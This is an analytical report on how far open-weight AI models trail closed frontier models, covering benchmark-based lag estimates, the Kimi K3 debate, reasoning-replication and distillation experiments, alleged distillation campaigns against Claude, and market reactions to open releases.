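A forward-looking lag is the time from a frontier model's release until an open-weight model matches it. The 93-day and 195-day figures don't measure that wait. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. On the Progress Index that Raschka used, K3 fell short of it and K3.1 Pro passed it, so the wait was 148 days unless another open-weight model matched it sooner. Someone who had used K3's 95-day lag in July to forecast that wait would have underestimated it by 53 days. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368, which no open-weight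 model had reached, so its forward-looking lag was still unknown.

An average lag can also be too low if it counts only the capabilities that open models have already matched, because it leaves out those that take longest to match. DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview on many tests after 130 days, but on one private test of unusual machine-learning tasks, no open-weight model had matched o1-preview even after 11 months.

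### Public tests and private ones

A May 2026 comparison worked more directly from scores, using 17 benchmarks. It set thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long after the first closed model an open-weight model first passed each one. This gave about 110 lags, each dated by the open model's release. Open models were 4–6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8–10 months behind on the eight private ones.

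The most likely reason is that developers can train their models for a public test. They may fail to remove its questions from their training data, or build training exercises that closely resemble it. Either way, the model's score rises more than its general ability does. Closed developers can do this too, but the difference between the two sets of tests suggests that open developers gain more from it.

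DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, is a good test of this explanation. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then roughly two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own evaluation and put V4 about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI had committed to a set of tests beforehand, so it could not pick the ones that made V4 look bad.

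| Test | Questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (visual puzzles) | No | 46% | 63% | 79% |

V4 matched or beat Opus 4.6 on the public tests in the table but was 16 or 17 points behind on the private ones. CAISI used a simpler form of item response theory to combine its results, on a scale where a model with 200 more points has three times the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time.

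However, the eight-month gap partly reflects CAISI's choices. CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects, but abstract reasoning and cyber security each had only one test among the nine that V4 took. If the weights are applied to those nine alone, the two private tests and the cyber test make up half the total, and V4 did badly on all three. Someone who cares mostly about science questions could reasonably want a different mix.

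CAISI also counted time differently. It found that V4 performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Epoch AI would count from the later date when a better model replaced GPT-5 at the frontier. On Epoch AI's scale, Gemini 3 Pro had done so by 18 November 2025, 157 days before V4 came out. The same finding could therefore be reported as a lag of eight months or five. This can't explain the whole disagreement, because CAISI also fitted trend lines to the leading American and Chinese models, and those were about eight months apart too.

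The size of the gap can depend heavily on subject matter, even when all the tests are public. In late 2025, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out three months after GPT-5. K2 Thinking scored 93.1% on a mathematics contest for high-school students, against GPT-5's 91.8%, and was within a point of GPT-5 on a broad test of academic knowledge. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, K2 Thinking scored 56.2%. Claude Opus 4, then more than five months old, had scored 66.7%.

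### Whether the lag is shrinking

In the 17-benchmark comparison, the lag was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had grown since, on both public and private tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. They argued that each benchmark suits only the period it comes from and that a single trend line across several years is misleading, so they divided the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents). For each era they chose about four typical tests, scaled the scores so that the best result on each test was 100, and averaged them. Then they measured how long open models took to match the era's first leading closed model.

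In the reasoning era, which began with o1-preview, open models took 8.5 months to catch up. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. Cloutier and colleagues say the time to catch up has roughly halved with each era.

The two analyses agree fairly well about 2026, at least on public tests, and differ mainly about R1. The 17-benchmark comparison counted each threshold that R1 passed as a lag of 4.3 months behind o1-preview. In Cloutier and colleagues' composite, R1 was still 12 points short, and the gap did not close until DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025. Open models have fallen slightly further behind since early 2025 if the lag then was four months, but have narrowed the gap a lot if it was eight and a half.

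The halving is also less regular than it sounds. There are only two changes to compare across the three eras, and the size of one depends on whether Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 started the agent era. The lag fell from 8.5 months to either 4.8, which is close to a halving, or 6, which is a fall of less than a third. Cloutier and colleagues prefer Opus 4.5 because it was more reliable to use, although GPT-5.2 did better on their tests.

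Their more persuasive claim is that progress follows a cycle in which a closed developer finds a new way to improve models and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. If that is right, backward-looking measurements are most misleading just after a breakthrough.

### The argument over Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*, published the next day, reported that K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena's web-page coding test and finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's wider text ranking. Shen (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post that K3 had narrowed China's gap with the United States to "a matter of weeks".

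K3 came third on Artificial Analysis's main index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and ahead of Opus 4.8. Fable 5 was 37 days old and Opus 4.8 was 49 days old, so scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, put K3's backward-looking lag on that index at 1.2–1.6 months. But scaling01 also calculated a preliminary ECI score for K3 from the results then available. That score fell between those of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which put K3 4.4–5.3 months behind.

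| Basis for the estimate | Kimi K3's lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2–1.6 months | scaling01 |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 95 days when the weights came out | Raschka |
| Preliminary ECI score | 4.4–5.3 months | scaling01 |
| Judgement from several rankings | 3–5 months | Interconnects |
| Judgement from tests and early use | At least 4 months, probably 6 | thezvi |

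The top two rows come from the same testing firm. The Intelligence Index is a hand-picked set of current tests, and by scaling01's count, 58% of its weight in July was on agent tasks and fairly short coding problems, which K3 was particularly good at. K3 was weaker at hard mathematics, scoring below GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, on Epoch AI's FrontierMath. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks was similarly weighted, with 24 testing vision or agent tasks. Even on that list, K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12, and Moonshot said at launch that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

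The claim that open models trail by a few weeks was therefore true of some useful skills but not of general capability, where three to six months fits the evidence better. K3's ECI score had a 90% interval of 153.9–158.2. The top of that range would put K3 just above GPT-5.4 Pro, the older of the two GPT "Pro" models that OpenAI released to the public that spring.

The argument was also partly about which lag mattered. Even on the index less favorable to K3, its backward-looking lag was about five months. By scaling01's trend lines, however, Chinese models would take roughly nine to eleven months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. The newsletter Interconnects, though enthusiastic about K3, said that even a nine-month lag would leave little time to prepare for harmful uses.

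### What could make the estimates wrong

Practice on public tests makes the lag look too short, and it is probably the most important bias in the estimates. Epoch AI lists it as a reason its own four-month estimate may be too low. Cloutier and colleagues found that K3 outscored Fable 5 on their composite of agent tests, yet they preferred Fable 5 for their daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better tools and largely to the limits of benchmarks.

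Poor hosting, by contrast, can lower a model's scores on private tests. To keep their questions secret, people who run these tests often avoid a Chinese developer's own service and rent the model from another company. If that company has set the model up badly, the model will score lower than it should, which could produce a longer lag on private tests even if no developer had practised for the public ones. CAISI's evaluation of V4 is good evidence against hosting as the main cause. CAISI ran the model on chips it rented itself, used DeepSeek's recommended settings, and checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond. V4 still did much worse on the private tests.

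Private tests are also partly exposed to closed developers. OpenAI has had access to much of FrontierMath, and testing a closed model on ARC-AGI means sending the questions to its developer's servers. If closed developers have benefited from this access, the 8–10 month lag measured on private tests is somewhat too long.

Developers sometimes keep their best models from the public, and most researchers don't count these towards the frontier. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced it on 7 April but released it only to selected partners, and scaling01 estimated that it was about as capable as Fable 5, which the public could use from 9 June. Open-weight models reached that level 148 days after Fable 5's release, 211 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, and 253 days after its first use inside Anthropic. For defenders, the lag from the announcement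 is probably the most useful measure, because they can begin to prepare once they know what is coming.

Unreleased models do less to explain why the lag might have changed. Cloutier and colleagues point out that OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training. If Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February, as they suppose, it waited 114 days to release Fable 5. Long delays for safety testing are not new, so they can't easily explain open models catching up faster in 2026.

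Missing results can push the estimate in either direction. Epoch AI gives a model an ECI score only when it has enough benchmark results, and its May 2026 data had no score for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If V4 Pro was better than Kimi K2.6, the real lag was shorter than the published one. In October 2025, Epoch AI suspected a similar error because it did not yet have scores for two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2, and expected both to beat DeepSeek's updated R1. But gpt-oss-120b later scored 140.8, below the updated R1's 142.2, so its missing score had not affected the estimate.

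Luck adds a smaller bias, because the first model to pass a mark has often done slightly better than it would on a second try. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances to pass a mark early by luck, which makes the measured lag a little too long.

### What has stayed the same

Since mid-2023, open-weight models have trailed closed ones by roughly three to nine months without falling further behind, according to a speaker from Artificial Analysis in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*. Most of the measurements here fall in or near that range. In 2026, for example, the British government's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in cyber skills, as Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465*. One exception was Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, which Epoch AI rated level with the best closed model in the summer of 2024. It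 stayed level until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

The range has held through two changes in how developers build models. This again suggests that open developers have raised their budgets or had outside help, but it can't show which.

The same lag in months now spans more frontier releases, however. By Cloutier and colleagues' count, OpenAI and Anthropic between them released a leading model every 120 days in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the agent era. An open-weight model four months behind was about one release behind in the reasoning era, and is now more than two behind.

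Estimates of whether the lag is growing or shrinking have been much less stable. They depend on whether one counts R1 as having matched o1-preview, and a single release can reverse several months of apparent decline. Four to six months is a sensible starting estimate of the lag for a capability that closely resembles popular public benchmarks, but eight to ten months is better supported for unfamiliar work. To settle whether either figure is falling, one group would have to run the same private tests on every major model for several years, with the open models properly hosted.

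## Experiments on copying reasoning ability

Open models have stayed within months of the frontier, which required their developers to copy new methods quickly. DeepSeek took only about four months to copy reasoning, and later experiments explain much of that speed. A good base model could already solve some hard problems some of the time, and fairly cheap training made it solve them much more often.

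### Training on answers a computer can check

*DeepSeek-R1* describes how DeepSeek trained V3-Base, a model that had learned to predict text but not to act as an assistant, on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. For mathematics problems, a program compared each final answer with the correct one and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, it ran the model's code against tests. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format, but no reward depended on the content of the reasoning steps. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically. It also avoided using a second neural network to judge the reasoning, since models in long training runs learn to exploit a judge's mistakes.

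The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares the model's answers with one another. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and answer i, with reward r_i, gets a score known as its advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

Leaving aside the reward for format, if 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer then scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one scores −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with bigger changes for scores further from zero. To keep training stable, the method limits how far one update can go and penalizes moving too far from a recent copy of the model.

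| Correct answers out of 16 | Score of each correct answer | Score of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 0 or 16 | 0 | 0 |

A rare success therefore changes the model a lot, but the model learns nothing from a question it always fails. V3-Base began with an average score of 15.6% on the 2024 AIME. A model with that chance of solving each problem would get at least one of 16 attempts right 93% of the time. With a 1% chance, it would do so only 15% of the time. Real problems vary in difficulty, but the calculation suggests why DeepSeek's first attempts, on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, made no progress. The company saw large gains only with models of 32 billion parameters or more.

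Training R1-Zero took 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, with about 5.3 million attempts in all. Its average AIME score rose to 77.9% (early accounts, including Mercer and colleagues', gave 71.0%). Its answers also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of reasoning to imitate. Some of the improvement came in a jump after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer. R1-Zero started from V3-Base, which had already been trained on a great deal of worked mathematics from the web, so reinforcement learning was probably strengthening habits learned there.

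### What the later stages added

R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples, made by cleaning up R1-Zero's solutions. Next, it trained the model with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with an extra reward for staying in one language. DeepSeek then used the improved model to write about 600,000 reasoning examples, added 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other tasks, and fine-tuned on all of them. A final round of reinforcement learning used both checkable problems and rewards for helpful and harmless replies.

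| Stage | AIME 2024 | Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | Open-ended replies (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After readable examples | 59.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 71.2 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

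The new ability came mainly from the simplest part of the process. The later stages hardly changed the AIME score, and the science score ended lower than R1-Zero's. The programming score on LiveCodeBench rose from 50.0% to 65.9%, but most of the extra work went into making the model pleasant and reliable to use, with methods other developers already knew.

Training R1-Zero and R1 was also cheap. DeepSeek put the cost at $294,000, assuming it rented its chips for $2 an hour. That is about a twentieth of the $5.6 million it reported for V3, though it excludes salaries and earlier experiments on smaller models. Any company that already had a strong base model could afford to try. DeepSeek's paper also described two approaches that had failed, grading individual steps and searching through trees of partial answers, so others could skip them.

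Some developers didn't need the R1 paper. Moonshot AI released Kimi k1.5, which was also trained with reinforcement learning, on the same day as R1 and reported a score of 77.5% on the AIME. Five days later, researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology described a small replication, which Mercer and colleagues summarise. The researchers trained Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on 8,000 problems and raised its AIME score from 16.7% to 33.3%. They used an older reinforcement learning method than GRPO, so GRPO's exact formula can't have mattered much.

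This success with a small model is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's early failures, unless the base model's training in mathematics made the difference. DeepSeek later got a similar result with an older Alibaba mathematics model, which scored 22.3% after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's assistant version. Alibaba released that base model in August 2024, a month before o1-preview, so the base model could not have learned from a reasoning model's outputs. This is good evidence that a model can develop this kind of reasoning without copying it from another model.

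### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Copying reasoning ability is still much easier than developing it through reinforcement learning. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. DeepSeek fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on the 800,000 examples it had made for R1. It also ran reinforcement learning directly on the same base model for more than 10,000 steps. The distilled version scored 72.6% on the AIME and 57.2% on LiveCodeBench, while the version trained only by reinforcement learning scored 47.0% and 40.2%.

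A likely reason is that the two methods provide very different amounts of information. In reinforcement learning, the model writes thousands of tokens and then receives one reward for all of them. A distilled model has a target for every token, and DeepSeek's examples averaged about 5,400 tokens each. But distillation requires a teacher that has already been trained. The comparison also leaves out distilling first and then applying reinforcement learning, which may be the best option for a small model. DeepSeek expected that combination to do substantially better but did not try it.

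In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined how few examples were needed to teach a model to reason. They collected 59,029 questions and had each one answered by Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model, which showed its reasoning at the time. They discarded questions that either of two Qwen models answered correctly, then chose 1,000 from 50 subject areas, favouring those with long chains of thought. Fine-tuning the ordinary assistant version of Qwen2.5-32B on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 data-centre chips.

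| Version of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| 1,000 Gemini examples (s1) | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| 800,000 R1 examples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | *DeepSeek-R1* |

The team raised s1's AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7% with a technique it called budget forcing. When the model was about to end its reasoning, the software added the word "Wait" to make it continue. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain was two more correct answers.

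The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Training on all 59,000 added little, while models trained on 1,000 examples chosen at random, or only for length or variety, scored about 30% worse on the AIME on average. Only 53.6% of the Gemini answers in the final set were correct, by the team's own grading. A model that improves this much from a thousand examples, nearly half with wrong answers, can't be learning much mathematics from them. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) explains the result by supposing that the ability was already latent in the base model, which fits what DeepSeek found with reinforcement learning.

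### How far cheap copying goes

A small model can learn to work through problems from a stronger one, but it still lacks much of the stronger model's knowledge. The s1 model beat o1-preview on competition mathematics but scored almost 14 points lower on GPQA Diamond, whose science questions require more specialist knowledge. A model trained on the R1 dataset's 800,000 examples, compared with s1's thousand, scored 16 points higher than s1 on the AIME but only 2.5 points higher on GPQA. DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, showed the same pattern more strongly. It beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on the AIME by 28.9% to 9.3% but lost to it on GPQA by 49.9% to 33.8%.

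*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the s1 team made an improved version, s1.1, by replacing the Gemini examples with ones from DeepSeek-R1, and trained Qwen models of several sizes on them. But most later work has used more data. OpenThoughts 3, an open dataset for general reasoning from 2025, has 1.2 million questions and about 10 billion tokens, according to RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*. Its developers probably would not have gone to that expense if a thousand examples had been enough for general use.

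Choosing a teacher model has also proved difficult. Lambert reports in *How distillation is used today* that the teams behind OpenThoughts and Olmo have struggled to benefit from the strongest available models, and that a smaller, unexpected model is often a better teacher. If so, access to the newest closed model helps developers who are trying to catch up less than one might expect.

These experiments provide little evidence about agents because they tested questions with short, checkable answers. An agent has to choose tools, recover from mistakes and keep working for hours, and nobody has shown that a thousand examples can teach a model to do that. Open models lag by longer on private tests of unfamiliar work, which is consistent with cheap copying giving strong results on familiar problems and weaker ones elsewhere.

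### What closed developers have reported

OpenAI suggested on 29 January 2025 that DeepSeek might have improperly distilled OpenAI's models to make R1. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes R1's reasoning examples to DeepSeek's own models. It also acknowledges that the web pages used to train V3-Base contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. The Hong Kong replication and the experiment with the older mathematics model show that DeepSeek could have produced R1's reasoning without copying o1, but they can't show that it did.

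Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It describes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic used network addresses, payment patterns and other account data to trace over 13 million of these exchanges to the Chinese company MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The users mainly wanted to copy Claude's abilities in programming, tool use and reasoning. Some prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out steps that could have led there. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

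OpenAI and Google published evidence of similar campaigns at about the same time (Wildeford, *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*). That summer, Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale to build Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Within a day, researchers objected that nobody had produced evidence and pointed to K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

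In September, three US agencies issued an advisory that named six Chinese companies and called distillation the "critical core" of their strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) lists allegations that include the use of GPT-4o outputs for Kimi K2 and Fable 5 outputs for K3. OpenAI then accused Moonshot of distillation too, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (30 September 2026).

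Anthropic's account is strong evidence that these companies collected Claude's outputs, but weak evidence about how much the outputs helped. Anthropic says that Chinese developers' advances depend "in significant part" on such extraction, though its report doesn't compare a model trained with Claude's outputs to one trained without them. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, since it competes with these companies and supports limits on selling them chips.

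### How much the copying helped

In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150–400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He thinks this could have improved a model meaningfully, since his team fine-tuned Olmo 3 on about 20 billion. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. The number of exchanges isn't enough to show that, because s1 needed only 1,000 examples, but DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model and probably had much less to gain than Muennighoff and colleagues did with s1.

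Lambert mainly argues that developers use copied data early in training, in the fine-tuning that introduces a model to a new kind of task. Most of the later improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts, as R1-Zero did, and another model's answers can't replace those attempts. As developers put more effort into reinforcement learning, distillation should account for less of the final result. He expects it to help most in areas where a company has little experience, such as research-level physics. Lambert isn't neutral either, since he builds open models and relies on synthetic data.

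He thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have been an important teacher for K3, which followed only weeks later. MiniMax's quick change of target shows that a company can start collecting data from a new model almost at once, so Moonshot could have used some Fable 5 data. But it would have had little time left for the long reinforcement learning that normally follows.

British and American government testers found that K3 was far weaker at cyber attacks than its general scores suggested. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation. Anthropic blocks Claude from answering advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's outputs would see few examples of that skill. But K3 was also weak at hard mathematics, which Anthropic has no reason to block. A simpler explanation is that Moonshot concentrated on programming and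 agent tasks. By the end of September, Anthropic was warning that another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking, and Z.ai is unlikely to have got that ability from filtered answers.

Cyber skills also provide a rough check on whether distillation explains most of the catching up. If it did, open models should trail much further behind in skills that closed developers block than in other skills. Yet the AI Security Institute's estimate of the lag in cyber skills is close to the general lag on public tests. The check is imperfect because general programming ability helps with hacking, and some of that ability may have come from distillation.

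Nobody has measured how many months distillation saves, but it is possible to work out what different answers would imply. Suppose it helps in the same way as extra compute, and that open developers' effective compute grows 14-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues gave for the leaders. Help equivalent to multiplying compute by m then shortens the lag by

12 × ln m / ln 14 months.

Distillation saves about two weeks if it is worth 10% more compute, 1.8 months if it is worth 50% more, and 3.2 months if it doubles effective compute. The official description of distillation as the core of Chinese strategy would imply a saving of at least 3.2 months. The experiments and Lambert's argument better fit a saving of between a few weeks and two months, with more in skills that are new to a company and almost nothing in mathematics. This estimate is a judgement that a controlled comparison on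 a large agent model could easily change.

### If closed developers hid or blocked more

OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought from the start, but open developers matched the model within months. Google used to show Gemini's reasoning, which made s1 possible, and later hid it too. By then anyone could get complete chains of thought from R1, as the s1 team did for its second version. Hiding the reasoning of closed models now deprives followers only of examples better than the best open model can write. But followers need those examples to teach their models new skills, and Lambert thinks answers without the reasoning would be very hard to train on. Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning, which suggests that Moonshot thought so too.

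Blocking the accounts is difficult. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic. Anthropic now shares information with other companies, checks some kinds of account more carefully, and is working on ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for training. Lambert doubts that these measures can stop determined companies while developers sell API access, which he expects no leading company to give up soon.

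If a block did work, Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, worst for independent companies such as Moonshot and milder for large technology firms with plenty of their own data. Based on the estimate above, the general lag might grow from 4–6 months to perhaps 5–8. The increase would take time to show, because companies would keep the data they had already collected and could go on learning from one another's open models.

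It would also affect some American developers. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent US developers building products on Chinese open models. The investment firm Sequoia Capital gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American company that used outputs from Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using their models in this way, so if Kimi were weaker, these developers would have to train on a weaker model's outputs.

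Keeping a training method secret could lengthen the lag much more than blocking outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that developers with little compute are unlikely to out-innovate those with a lot, so replicating the leaders' innovations is an important way to keep up. When OpenAI launched o1, it announced that reinforcement learning had produced the model's chain of thought and that longer thinking gave better answers. DeepSeek and Moonshot could work out much of the rest. A company that found an equally important method and sold only the finished answers might give its followers far less information.

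## How companies, prices and markets responded to open releases

Closed developers have to expect that within months open rivals will match much of what they release. People disagree about whether this speeds up the leading companies, slows them down or hardly affects them.

Yasir Atalan of CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that everyone, including competitors, builds on each improvement a developer publishes, so each generation of technology is replaced sooner. He wrote this in *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, an early response to R1. In July 2026 a coalition of developers and cloud companies made the related argument that open weights strengthen competition, according to *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*.

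Lambert (2026) describes open models as followers in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*. He writes that every four to six months, a new open model prompts claims that the gap to the best closed models has never been smaller. Artzi writes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that if the allegations of distillation are true, closed companies are paying for much of the research behind open models.

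Others worry that free models will slow frontier AI development by making it unprofitable. bturtel, in *Flooding the AI Frontier*, argues that free models weaken AI companies' power to set prices, which makes huge research budgets harder to justify. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Economic Warfare & Chinese AI* describes this as a Chinese strategy to remove the profit motive for developing frontier models.

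Open models have rarely led broad rankings, as Lambert's account implies, but a company that trails can still push the leader to launch sooner. It can also take enough customers from the leader to shrink the leader's next research budget. Rankings therefore can't settle the argument, and what the leaders did after strong open releases is better evidence.

### What OpenAI did after R1

R1 became famous about a week after its release, when DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's list of free apps. On 27 January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model impressive and wrote that "we will pull up some releases" (The Hill, *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'*). His statement is unusually direct evidence that an open release can change a closed developer's schedule.

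Altman named no models or dates, though. He also said OpenAI was mostly excited to carry on with its research roadmap, according to Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better*. OpenAI launched o3-mini four days later, as it had planned since December. Launching a finished model early gets it to the public sooner but doesn't necessarily speed up development of the next one.

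R1 had a clearer effect on how much reasoning OpenAI let users see. On 31 January, OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, said on Reddit that the company was working on showing "a bunch more" of it very soon. Kowatek's *Sam Altman* (2025) reports that Altman credited DeepSeek with pushing it in this direction. OpenAI also had a plausible motive, since hiding its models' reasoning protected it less from imitators once anyone could see R1's.

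In the same session Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness and needed a new strategy. He also said that not all his colleagues agreed and that it wasn't the company's highest priority, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). OpenAI released gpt-oss six months later. Industry insiders who spoke to Fortune (2025) that April gave other reasons for the change. They said business customers wanted models they could inspect and adapt, and OpenAI's shrinking lead made a fully closed approach harder to defend. R1 probably hastened a decision that customers were already pushing for.

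The evidence on prices and spending is weaker. McKay's *Key Takeaways from OpenAI's Reddit AMA* reports that OpenAI wanted to make its services more affordable, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told ChinaTalk that costs were already falling when R1 appeared. OpenAI announced Stargate, its data-centre project, on 21 January, one day after R1's release, so it must have planned that spending earlier and not in response to R1. OpenAI didn't abandon the project after R1 either, and its executives stressed in the AMA how much they needed it.

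### Chip shares and bond yields

Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January because investors feared that developers who could train good models cheaply would buy fewer chips. But DeepSeek had published the cost of training V3, the expensive part of the work, a month earlier, and it didn't disclose R1's own training cost until that September, as Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) notes. The fall therefore probably owed a lot to sudden attention. Atalan expected cheaper training to raise demand for chips, because people often use more of a resource in total when they use it more efficiently (Jevons' paradox).

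One day's trading is weak evidence of how investors generally see open models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) examines how yields on US government bonds, the interest investors demand for holding them, moved around 47 model releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. In theory, people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer in future or to die in a catastrophe, so either belief should push long-term yields up. An earlier study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that yields fell around releases of mostly closed models.

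Björkegren's method is called an event study. It averages price movements around many similar events, in the hope that unrelated news cancels out. Because the releases often came close together, he estimated the effects of both kinds at once:

Δy_t = μ + Σ α_s O_{t,s} + Σ β_s C_{t,s} + ε_t.

Here Δy_t is the change in yield on day t, μ is the general trend and ε_t is the unexplained remainder. O_{t,s} is the number of open releases s trading days before day t, and C_{t,s} is the number of closed ones. The sums run from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after it. The α values add up to the total change in yield around a typical open release, and the β values add up to the total for a typical closed release.

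The yields moved in opposite directions. The table gives the change in hundredths of a percentage point, which traders call basis points.

| Thirty-year US government bonds | Around open releases | Around closed releases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +11 to +15 | −13 to −18 | 27 to 30 |
| Protected against inflation | +7 to +9 | −7 to −10 | 15 to 18 |

For ordinary bonds, a difference this large would arise less than 1% of the time if the two kinds of release had the same effect. The rise around open releases is less certain, with p-values of 0.04 to 0.08, and it became hard to distinguish from the trend when Björkegren used five-day windows or controlled for other news. The pattern didn't depend on any single release. He found no consistent difference when he divided the releases by capability or distance from the frontier, or when he divided the open ones by whether a Chinese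 company had made them.

The size of the estimated effect is a reason to doubt it. If the estimates are taken literally, the 23 open releases raised thirty-year yields by a total of 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points, and the 24 closed releases lowered them by 3.1 to 4.3 points. Long-term yields averaged only about 4.25% in 2023 and 2024. It seems more likely that some releases coincided with other economic news than that bond traders cared so much about Gemma or Grok. Björkegren's causal reading requires release dates to be unrelated to anything else that moves yields.

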